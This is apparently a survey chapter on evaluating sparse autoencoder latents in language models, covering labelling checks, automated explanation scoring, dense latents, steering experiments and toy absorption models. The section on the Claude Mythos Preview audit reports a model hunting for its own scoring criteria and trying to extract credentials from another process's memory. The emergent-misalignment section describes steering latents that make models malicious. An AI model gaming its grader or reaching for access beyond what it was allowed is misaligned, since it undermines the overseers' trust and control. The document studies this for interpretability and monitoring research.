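The standard example of both checks is a latent that Bricken and colleagues described in October 2023. It is one of 4,096 latents in a dictionary for their one-layer transformer, and its top examples are in Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu share. They chose it, along with latents for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits), because a program can recognise each of these kinds of text and so serve as a proxy for the concept.

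The proxy for Arabic script gives each token s the score

log (P(s | Arabic script) / P(s))

where the numerator is the token's estimated probability in Arabic-script text and the denominator is its probability in the whole dataset. A token that is ten times as common in Arabic script as in the dataset scores log 10, or about 2.3, and a token that is rarer in Arabic script scores below zero.

To check specificity, Bricken and colleagues made a histogram of the latent's activations and coloured it by the proxy. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, which is more than 600 times as high. The 81% is an overall figure, and the share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where the activation is above 5.

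Even 25% is nearly 200 times the base rate, but it means that most of the weakest activations are on something other than Arabic script. These weak activations matter less than their number suggests, because a latent adds its decoder direction in proportion to its activation. When Bricken and colleagues weighted the histogram by activation, most of the total came from Arabic script. Weak activations outside the concept may also indicate that a decoder direction is slightly wrong. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small angle between the decoder direction and the feature the model uses would show up as inconsistent behaviour at low activations.

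Sensitivity was weaker. In a random sample of texts, the latent failed to activate on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another latent specific to Arabic script was active on exactly those instances. The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the latent typically responds only to the last, while a different latent responds to the first. Several latents therefore represent Arabic script together, so calling any one of them "the Arabic-script latent" slightly overstates what it covers.

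To measure specificity and sensitivity together, Bricken and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between the latent's activation and the proxy over 40 million tokens. This correlation is 1 when two quantities rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. It was 0.74 with negative proxy scores set to zero.

The other three latents show how much the correlation depends on the proxy. The DNA latent had a correlation of 0.8, and nearly all the disagreements that Bricken and colleagues inspected were the proxy's mistakes. The proxy missed sequences containing a space, such as "TGG AGT", on which the latent was active. The base64 latent had a correlation of only 0.38, which they attribute mostly to the proxy also accepting hexadecimal strings, which have a separate latent in the dictionary. The Hebrew latent had a correlation of 0.55, possibly because another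 latent handles part of the encoding of Hebrew characters.

### Ratings of ordinary latents

Few concepts have a proxy like this. Bricken and colleagues give text about fantasy games as an example of something a program could not easily define. To cover a broader sample, their co-author Adam Jermyn rated 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were latents and which were neurons. He scored how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and whether it fitted both the activating texts and the tokens that the latent or neuron promotes. The median score for intervals from latents was 12, and the team considered any score above 8 quite interpretable. The explanations fitted intervals of strong activation better than weak ones, as with Arabic script.

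Templeton and colleagues (2024) applied a finer-grained check to latents of Claude 3 Sonnet. They had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how strongly individual texts expressed a latent's supposed concept, and compared the ratings with the latent's activations. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach. Its rating model gives a text 0 if it does not express the concept, 1 if it partly expresses it and 2 if it clearly expresses it.

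Ratings of this kind measure specificity, because each rated text comes with an activation and we can check whether strong activations go with high ratings. Their quality also depends on the rater. Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini, a common choice for this work, with the larger GPT-4o. The smaller model agreed on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o had rated 0 and 79% of those it had rated 2, but only 45% of those it had rated 1.

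### Explanations written by a language model

Nobody can read examples for millions of latents, so researchers have language models do it. Bills and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. One model, the explainer, reads texts that activate a latent and writes a short explanation. Another, the scorer, uses only the explanation to predict which other texts or tokens activate the latent. If its predictions are good, the explanation must contain useful information.

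Paulo and colleagues built an open-source version for SAEs. They gave Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages for each latent, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed. Writing explanations for a million latents would cost about $200. Scoring costs much more, and they compared several ways to do it:

- In simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, the scorer predicts the latent's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.
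- In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides which of them activate the latent.
- In fuzzing, the scorer reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places.

If a latent's explanation is "words about cold", the scorer in detection should accept "She put the ice in the freezer" and reject "The meeting starts at noon". In fuzzing, it should accept the first sentence if "ice" and "freezer" are marked, and reject it if "put" is marked. If a latent is active on the word "return" only in financial news, the explanation "the word return" does well at fuzzing because it identifies the right token, but badly at detection because it also fits texts where the latent is inactive.

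| Method | Cost for 100,000 latents | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | not reported separately |

The costs are for scoring 100 passages per latent with Llama 3.1 70B. For the human ratings, people compared 81 explanations with at least five passages each. These ratings suggest that the cheaper scores are nearly as good as simulation, though the sample is small.

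### Explanations that are too broad or too narrow

The examples an explainer reads affect the kind of mistake it makes. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based on the top examples were concise and specific but did not cover weaker activations. Explanations based on examples from the whole activation range covered more, but some were too broad to be useful. A researcher who uses only top examples to write and score explanations won't notice that the explanations miss weaker activations.

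Puri and colleagues distinguish several kinds of failure. Their "clarity" test has a language model write new texts from the description and checks whether they activate the unit more than random texts do. "Purity" measures whether strong activations occur only on the concept. In one example, a unit responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is described only as "belt". The description scores well on purity, because the activating texts contain the word "belt", and badly on clarity, because most texts about belts don't activate the unit. Another unit responds to "each" and to many unrelated words, so its purity is low as well.

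They also found that a high simulation score does not guarantee high clarity or purity. Among existing descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity than average, and their purity was below average.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, similar to those of Paulo and colleagues, and concludes that most of its explanations are faithful. Guessing would score 0.5 with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, as in Paulo and colleagues' tests. The medians mean that for half of the latents, the scorer misjudged about a quarter or more of the passages, but they don't directly show what share of the explanations is wrong.

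An explanation can get a respectable score on an even mixture of activating and non-activating passages and still be much too broad, because activating passages are rare in real text. Paulo and colleagues estimate that they make up less than 0.01% of the total for a typical latent. Suppose a latent is active in 1,000 of 10 million passages, and a scorer using its explanation correctly judges 75% of the activating passages and 75% of the others. The scorer finds 750 activating passages but wrongly accepts about 2.5 million others, so only 0.03% of the passages it accepts activate the latent.

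The opposite failure, where a latent doesn't activate on everything its label covers, is harder to detect. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) give GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages that activate a latent, without a written explanation, ask for ten similar new ones, and count how many activate it. In early trials they also included an explanation, but this made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, which they attribute to the explanations being too general and imprecise.

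They applied this to the Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the passages were at fault, human raters compared 62 that had failed to activate a latent with real activating examples. The raters judged 79% of these passages indistinguishable from the real examples, close to the 83% for passages that did activate the latent.

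A sensitivity of 0.5 or less is uncommon among well-explained latents, but the test covers the easier cases because it excludes rare latents and latents that need more than ten tokens of earlier context. These exclusions removed 79% of the original sample. Sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for SAEs with a million. One known cause of lower sensitivity is absorption, in which a more specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs.

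### How stable the scores are

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a latent keeps its score when someone repeats the evaluation with a different corpus, a different random sample of activating texts, a different explainer or a reworded explanation. They measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. It is 1 if every latent always gets the same score and about 0 if one score is no guide to the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The table gives the results for Pythia 160M, followed by Apertus 8B.

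| What changes | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.16 |
| Sample of activating texts | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.02 / −0.05 |
| Explainer | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.57 / 0.44 |
| Wording | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.86 / 0.93 |

Detection and simulation scores hardly change with rewording, as one would hope, but they change a great deal with the sample. The ten best-scoring latents in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another little more than expected by chance. Averages over many latents were much steadier, so a paper can report a reproducible mean even though the individual scores are mostly noise. The type of SAE accounted for at most 11% of the variation in any score, less than the evaluation choices combined.

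A low intraclass correlation between corpora is not always a fault, since a latent for programming code should score differently on Wikipedia. But the correlation was also poor between the Pile and C4, two collections of general web text. The small samples may be partly responsible. Each corpus had 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens in total, while Paulo and colleagues used 10 million. A rare latent activates on few passages in a sample that small. The intraclass correlation also falls when latents differ little in quality, even if the scores are precise.

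Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing was the score closest to human judgement, but van der Ben and colleagues found that it changes even when only the wording of the explanation changes. The two studies used different models, SAEs and scorers, so neither result refutes the other, but a single fuzzing score is weak evidence for a label.

None of this tests whether the explanations are correct, and large SAE releases sometimes don't include such tests. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2026), He and colleagues evaluate how well their Qwen3 SAEs reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions, but leave automated labelling to future work. They found that SAEs on the residual stream and MLP outputs generally preserved predictions better than SAEs on attention outputs. They support the word "interpretable" in the title with a single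 example, a latent for refusals. To find it, they ran one refusal to help with hacking through the SAE and kept the latents that were active on at least five of its tokens. They then chose the one that worked best when amplified. The activation step alone could not have identified it, because latents for apologies or computer security might be active on the same tokens.

### Latents that are active on a large share of tokens

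Although training favours sparsity, some latents are active on 10% to 50% of all tokens. Researchers call them dense latents, and some have tried to remove them with an extra penalty during training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) examines whether dense latents are a by-product of training or reflect something in the language model.

Researchers took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and removed the space spanned by its dense latents' directions from the model's activation vectors. A new SAE trained on the altered vectors had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of other latents, the new SAE still learned dense latents. Dense latents therefore result from the activation vectors and not only from the training procedure.

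Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder vectors and nearly opposite decoder directions. Together, a pair can represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line, which a single latent cannot do. If the quantity matters at every token, one or the other latent will be active much of the time.

Sun and colleagues sorted some of the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B into six classes:

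| Class | What the latents track or do |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next |
| Alphabet | Promote or suppress tokens with a particular first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to function words |
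| Principal component | The direction in which activation vectors vary most |

Top examples are a poor guide to most of these latents. Interpreting a position latent requires seeing how its activation changes along a text, but a list of the passages where it peaks shows only a mix of unrelated subjects. An alphabet latent concerns the first letter of the next token, so the words on which it is active may have nothing visible in common. Its logit projection is far more useful. Sun and colleagues found 114 such latents at layer 25, 21 of them dense, by looking for latents whose 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens nearly all start with the same letter.

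Context-binding latents may represent different things in different texts. One pair at layer 12 seems to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues amplified each latent of the pair and had a language model judge which latent's activating examples the continuation resembled. The judge was undecided in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts. This is consistent with the pair tracking whichever topic is current, though Sun and colleagues can't rule out a general meaning that nobody has recognised. In either case, top examples from many different texts would look like a random mixture.

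Nullspace latents have no readable examples or token lists. Some of them affect how confident the model is. A vector that the unembedding maps to almost zero still makes the residual stream longer, so the final normalisation divides the stream by a larger number. This brings the logits closer together and makes the prediction less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed one pair of these latents, the model's predictions became more certain. The effect was much smaller when they held the normalisation fixed.

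Fewer than half of the dense latents were explained. Some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Others may span the right space without aligning with the individual quantities the model represents, because latents that are nearly always active together can be mixed in many ways without affecting the reconstruction.

### Activity without a known effect

Activating texts show when a latent is active, but not what it causes. Bricken and colleagues point out that because an SAE learns from activation vectors, a latent could in theory capture a regularity in the training text that the language model never uses. They found some evidence against this in their one-layer model. Given an explanation based only on activating texts, Claude could tell the tokens a latent promotes from random tokens 74% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

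For some latents, the effect on the model's output is much easier to describe than the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found a latent at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. Among the latents they sampled at this layer, those with low fuzzing scores tended slightly to have effects on the output that were easier to explain.

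## What changes when one latent is switched off or amplified

Researchers test how a latent affects a model's output by changing only that latent's activation while the model runs, then comparing the result with the original output.

### Ablation, clamping and steering

An activation vector x equals the reconstruction x̂ plus the reconstruction error e, and latent i contributes the term f_i d_i to x̂. Researchers can change this term in three ways:

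- Ablation removes it: x′ = x − f_i d_i
- Clamping sets the latent's activation to a chosen value c: x′ = x + (c − f_i) d_i
- Steering adds a chosen multiple α of the decoder direction: x′ = x + α d_i

The later layers then run on x′ instead of x. Suppose the latent has an activation of 3 on one token and 0 on the next.

| Intervention | Change where f_i = 3 | Change where f_i = 0 |
|---|---|---|
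| Ablation | −3 d_i | none |
| Clamping to 10 | +7 d_i | +10 d_i |
| Steering with α = 10 | +10 d_i | +10 d_i |

Ablation is clamping with c = 0, and it can only show what a latent contributes where it is already active. Clamping to a nonzero value and steering also work on texts where the latent is inactive, so they can test whether an interpretation holds beyond the texts it was based on. Many papers call both methods "steering".

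### Keeping the reconstruction error

All three formulas start from x, so they keep the error e. Passing x̂ − f_i d_i to the later layers instead would remove the error along with the latent. Suppose the correct token's logit is 5.0 in a normal run, 4.2 when the later layers receive x̂, and 3.9 when they receive x̂ − f_i d_i. Only 0.3 of the total 1.1 drop is due to the latent.

An SAE's reconstruction error can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) report that their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance of the activation vectors, which leaves up to 35% in the error. They kept this error unchanged in their experiments.

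When Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measure single latents in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, they avoid the problem in another way, by leaving the error out of both runs and comparing x̂ − f_i d_i with x̂. Both comparisons isolate the same change, −f_i d_i, but the later layers are nonlinear, so applying it to x̂ may have a different effect than applying it to x. Keeping the error stays closer to how the model normally runs, but the error may contain part of the feature that the latent represents, and ablating the latent would leave that part in place.

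### How strongly to amplify

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a later edition of Templeton and colleagues' paper, reports that they usually had to clamp a latent beyond its highest activation in the SAE's training data before anything interesting happened. They suspect this is because a latent is normally active together with related latents, and they were changing only one. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times that maximum. At around 100 times, in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

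Normalisation is one likely reason that strong amplification produces nonsense. Gemma and Llama models normalise the residual stream before each attention and MLP step and before the unembedding. If the residual stream has length 100 and a researcher adds a vector of length 1,000 along d_i, at right angles to the stream, rescaling shrinks the original content to about a tenth of its usual size, so the later layers receive little besides d_i.

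Some latents need a much larger steering coefficient than others, so a latent that does nothing at one strength may still work at a higher one. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested coefficients up to 20 on latents already screened for some effect on the output. In a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of the latents at layer 20 did not respond within this range, compared with 46% at layer 36.

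### The Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known example is latent 31,164,353 in Templeton and colleagues' dictionary of 34 million latents. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while some weaker ones are on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also activates on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. It had the highest average activation of any latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language Templeton and colleagues show.

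When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. Later in the week they published this result, Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* presented a version of the model that focused its replies on the bridge because the latent was turned up.

The experiment shows that a large push along this direction makes the model write about the bridge, but it is weaker evidence of what the latent does in ordinary use. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that Anthropic's own rating method rates a median text where the latent is active as "irrelevant" to the bridge. The critique compares naming the latent after its most extreme activations to calling water "the drowning liquid". Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that weak activations are less specific, and argue that the largest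 activations have the most impact on behaviour. They may be right, but clamping the latent to ten times its maximum cannot confirm this, because the latent never reached such values in the training data.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a latent, in a dictionary of a million, that is active on many kinds of programming error, including division by zero and misspelled variables in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. Given correct code, the model produced an error message when this latent was clamped to three times its maximum activation. Clamping it to −5 times the maximum on code that did contain an error made the model give the output of the corrected code. With a small change to the prompt, the model rewrote the code without the error, though the paper notes that this result depends on details of the prompt.

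Another latent is active on functions that perform addition, including functions that only call another function that adds. Templeton and colleagues clamped it to five times its maximum activation while the model worked out the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model output 3 and an explanation that the function returns the sum of its inputs. We would not expect the wrong answer and the explanation to agree like this if the latent had only made the model more likely to mention addition.

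These examples were selected, so they don't show how often a label predicts a latent's effect. Anthropic called the experiments "qualitative" in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a follow-up on social biases.

### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

Steering can also support an interpretation of a direction that its activating texts only weakly suggest. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then used an SAE to look for the cause.

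Their SAE has 2.1 million latents, 64 of which are active on each token, and they trained it on the middle layer of GPT-4o before any chat training. They asked the model 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) and computed how much each latent's average activation rose. They averaged this rise over nine misaligned models, ranked the latents by it, and kept the top 1,000.

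A rise in a latent's activation could be a side effect of the fine-tuning, so researchers steered the original model with each of the 1,000 latents by adding a multiple of its decoder direction at every token. For the most promising latents, they adjusted the strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. They identified ten latents whose directions made the original model misaligned when added and reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models when subtracted.

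The strongest of these, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, was number 10 in the ranking. The texts that activate it most are mainly toxic speech by morally questionable characters. In chat data it is active on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, especially those that tell the model to play a character. Steering with it produced answers in the style of a comically evil villain. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm, and their decoder directions are more similar to one another than random directions are, but far from identical.

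A plausible explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character during its original training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the ones who would give it. These characters also behave badly in other ways, so the misalignment extends beyond bad advice.

The search used the same questions to choose the latents and to measure their effects, which probably exaggerates the effects of the chosen latents. But the ten latents worked across several misaligned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) later applied the approach to four models with public weights. Steering with single latents raised the misalignment rate of aligned models to as much as 62% and brought misaligned models back to near their original rates.

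No single latent accounts for all the changes in the fine-tuned models' behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while steering with the sarcasm and satire latent did produce factual errors. Wang and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned models for several kinds of bad behaviour, and no model showed the same pattern as steering with any one latent.

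The toxic persona latent might still be useful as a warning sign. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Across the synthetic datasets Wang and colleagues examined, the rise in this latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. However, the latent was not very active in models fine-tuned on data written by people, even though some of these gave misaligned answers. Those models were also less coherent, and Wang and colleagues think their misalignment had a different cause.

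### SAE latents in the audit of Claude Mythos Preview

Developers now use latents to examine models before release. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The team used it partly to monitor transcripts from the model's training. They identified latents for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks, measured their activations on samples of these transcripts, and flagged any transcript on which a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set.

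A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those where the latent was active for an uninteresting reason, such as a text that discussed deception. People reviewed the most concerning groups. In one flagged transcript, a latent labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its score, which it eventually found. Monitoring of this kind requires only that a latent is active at the right moments, whatever the latent causes.

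The team also steered with latents, and here the labels were less reliable. An early version of the model had been asked to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but it had no credentials for the signature. It searched for them and finally tried to extract them from the memory of another running process. A latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the attempt. Amplifying this latent strongly suppressed the behaviour, contrary to what the label suggests, because the model more often stopped and refused. Subtracting the direction also reduced the searching, but the model then worked on the task by ordinary means.

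In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common and stronger amplification made it rarer. Anthropic's explanation is that these latents represent both the action and its wrongness, so amplifying them slightly makes the action more prominent, while amplifying them strongly triggers refusal. To support this, Anthropic compared the latent's direction with emotion vectors it had computed from stories about characters who feel those emotions. The ten most similar vectors were all for intense negative emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". However, these three had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the latent's direction, so the support is slight.

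Anthropic also found that the effect of steering with a given latent often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. This complicates comparisons like those of Wang and colleagues, because a latent whose activation rises during training may also change in its effect. Anthropic found no clear correlation between how much a latent's activation shifted over post-training and how strongly the latent affected behaviour.

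### Why activating texts may not predict the effect

SAE training usually ignores the model's output, so nothing requires a latent's effect to match the texts that activate it.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each latent two scores. The input score is high for latents that capture a pattern in the model's input, and the output score is high for latents that have a recognisable effect on its output. One latent, which is active on tokens such as "primary", has an input score of 0.82 but a low output score. Moderate steering with it has no meaningful effect, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as if completing "primary school". Another latent has a low input score but an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produces fluent text on a consistent subject.

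The first latent has a somewhat interpretable effect, since it promotes a likely next word, but a label such as "the word primary" would lead a researcher to expect text about primary things. Computing the output score takes a single run of the model and no examples of the concept, so it is a quick way to screen latents before steering. Such screening matters because SAEs did poorly on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, and researchers usually pick latents by the texts that activate them.

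More elaborate activation statistics don't remove the problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) examined the common practice of scoring latents by how closely their activations track a behaviour, then steering with the highest-scoring ones. Across several tasks and steering methods, this did not select the most effective latents. Some useful latents ranked too low, possibly because larger dictionaries split a broad concept among several latents.

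Another response is to label a latent by its effect on the output instead of by the texts that activate it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) proposes two methods for doing this. It tests each description in two ways, against the inputs that activate the latent and against the latent's effect on the output. Combining the two new methods with the usual input-based one gave the best results on both tests. The output-based descriptions were often more abstract versions of the input-based ones, and sometimes the two together suggested a meaning that neither conveyed alone.

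### Latents whose effect changes with the text

Describing a latent's effect means assuming that the effect is roughly the same each time. Hoang and colleagues tested this assumption on Gemma 2 2B, using three layer 12 SAEs with about 65,000 latents each. They distinguish value-like latents, which represent fixed information such as a fact about Paris, from pointer-like latents, which support an operation such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

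For the value-like group, they used questions about which country a city is in. A trained mask selected the latents needed to change the model's answer for Paris from France to Japan without changing other facts about the city. For the pointer-like group, they used four tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt. In the first, the model copies the word that followed an earlier sequence of random words. In the second, it applies made-up rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin". The third assigns arbitrary labels to words, and the fourth is translation, which also draws on knowledge from training. They selected latents that were active on at least 90% of the examples in a task.

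Removing the nine pointer-like latents that one SAE had for the labelling task reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activations left it at 93.6% on average.

To see whether a latent has a consistent effect, Hoang and colleagues removed it in up to 64 different texts and recorded the change in all the logits each time. This gives one vector Δ per text. They then computed the average cosine similarity over all n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different texts:

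C = (sum of Δ_a · Δ_b / (|Δ_a| |Δ_b|)) / (n(n − 1))

If removing a latent always lowers the logit for "France" and changes nothing else, C is 1. If removing a copying latent lowers "apple" by 2 in one text and "car" by 2 in another, the two vectors are at right angles and C is 0. A low C can also mean the effects mix a few fixed patterns, so Hoang and colleagues check whether the vectors lie mostly within a few dimensions. They call the effects diffuse if no such structure explains them, and undefined if none of their tests supports an answer.

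| Latents | Number classified | Single direction | Few dimensions | Diffuse | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 277 | 441 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 452 | 759 |
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 74 | 159 |

Matryoshka SAEs are a variant of TopK. Another 26 value-like latents fall into rarer classes, and thousands more have too few measurable effects to classify.

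Between 14% and 36% of the value-like latents had effects confined to a few dimensions, compared with about 1% of the pointer-like ones. The low figure for pointer-like latents makes sense for an operation such as copying, because a latent that helps copy "apple" in one text and "car" in another has to affect different tokens. But very few latents of either kind had effects in a single consistent direction. For example, removing a latent for France might make the names of other countries more likely in one sentence and change the grammar in another.

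Switching off latent i always changes the residual stream at layer 12 by −f_i d_i, so only the size of this change varies between texts. Differences in direction arise in the later layers, which combine the change with the rest of the residual stream. The logit projection misses these differences because it gives each latent one fixed list of promoted tokens. They are also a problem for steering, because adding the same vector can have different effects on different prompts, even if the latent has a clear label and the model needs it for the task.

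The gap between the two groups is less certain than it appears in the table. The 239 pointer-like cases count a latent once for each task that selected it, and two thirds of them are undefined. The mask for the value-like group selected 12,900 latents from the ReLU SAE, about a fifth of the dictionary, and these are unlikely to all represent facts about cities. Hoang and colleagues also studied only one layer of one small model, and measured the effect of removing a latent. Amplifying a latent far beyond its normal range could have a more uniform effect, as it did with the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

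## Tests in which the right features are known in advance

The checks described above can expose a bad label, but they can't establish that a dictionary contains the right directions, because nobody has a list of the features a language model represents. Testing for the right directions requires cases where the answer is known. Researchers can build activation vectors from directions they chose themselves, or they can test a language model on a property with a known answer, such as a word's first letter or its meaning in a sentence.

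### Red triangles

Suppose every input is a shape with a colour. An SAE could learn one latent for "red" and another for "triangle", or a single latent for "red triangle". Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, studied the smallest case, equivalent to two colours and two shapes. Their toy model compresses the four features into two dimensions, with the two colours as opposite directions on one line and the two shapes as opposite directions on a perpendicular line. A red triangle whose colour has strength a and whose shape has strength b is the point (a, b).

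SAEs trained on these points mostly learned diagonal columns, each combining one colour and one shape. The L1 penalty favours this, as in the earlier three-column example, because representing (1, 1) takes a total activation of 2 with separate columns but only √2 (about 1.41) with one diagonal column.

In the first dataset, colour and shape always had the same strength, so every point was on a diagonal. A reader argued in a comment on the post that the combinations were therefore the true features, and Anders agreed. The second dataset is a fairer test because the two strengths, a and b, vary independently between 0 and 1. Separate columns need a total activation of a + b, which averages 1. Diagonal columns need √2 times the larger of a and b, which averages 0.94. The difference is small, but the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly than on the first dataset.

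Anders and colleagues then let three quarters of the inputs contain only a colour or only a shape. Reconstructing a lone colour of strength a takes a total activation of a with its own column and 1.41a with diagonal ones. Over the whole dataset, the total activation needed for exact reconstruction now averages 0.63 with separate columns and 0.77 with diagonal ones. More SAEs found the true features, but many still learned combinations, and no learning rate or penalty weight reliably prevented this. Since the penalty is now lower for the true features, training probably got stuck in a worse solution. Anders and colleagues saw preliminary signs that larger dictionaries get stuck less often.

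Penalising similarity between columns didn't help. Four diagonal directions are exactly as far apart as four directions along the axes, so the penalty is the same for both.

With more colours and shapes, an SAE gains less by learning combinations instead of individual features. Five colours and three shapes make 8 features and 15 combinations, while 20 of each make 40 features and 400 combinations, each of which is rare. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the true features when combinations are rare enough, except perhaps for a colour and a shape that nearly always occur together, but they did not test this. A larger dictionary may make the problem worse, because one with 400 spare columns could still store every combination.

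### How a general latent falls silent

Some features never occur without a more general one. For example, every comma is a punctuation mark, and the word "short" always starts with S. This one-sided dependence causes absorption, in which a latent for the general feature does not activate on some inputs because the decoder direction of a more specific latent already includes the general feature's direction.

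Let the general feature have direction (1, 0) and the specific one (0, 1), both with strength 1. The activation vector is (1, 0) when the general feature occurs alone and (1, 1) when both occur. The vector (0, 1) never occurs. Now let the specific latent's column take on a share δ of the general direction, and reduce the general latent's activation on (1, 1) to 1 − δ. With columns of length 1, the reconstruction of (1, 1) is exact in every row of this table:

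| δ | Specific latent's column | General latent's activation | Specific latent's activation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | (0.45, 0.89) | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The total falls steadily as δ rises, so any increase in absorption lowers the L1 penalty. At δ = 1 the general latent does not activate when the specific feature occurs. Its encoder vector is then (1, −1), whose dot product is 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (1, 1). A penalty on the number of active latents is also lower at δ = 1, because one latent is active instead of two when the specific feature occurs.

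In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this result in which the length of the columns isn't fixed and the total falls from 2 to 1. They also trained SAEs on four synthetic features at right angles to one another. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a feature present in 5% of inputs could occur only together with one present in 25%, the SAE learned exactly the pattern in the last row of the table.

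The general latent's column still matched its feature perfectly, so a researcher who compared only columns with the known features would judge the latent correct, even though it missed a fifth of the feature's occurrences. Some of the latents with matching columns in Bal's artificial model were silent for a different reason, but they also show why researchers need to check activations as well.

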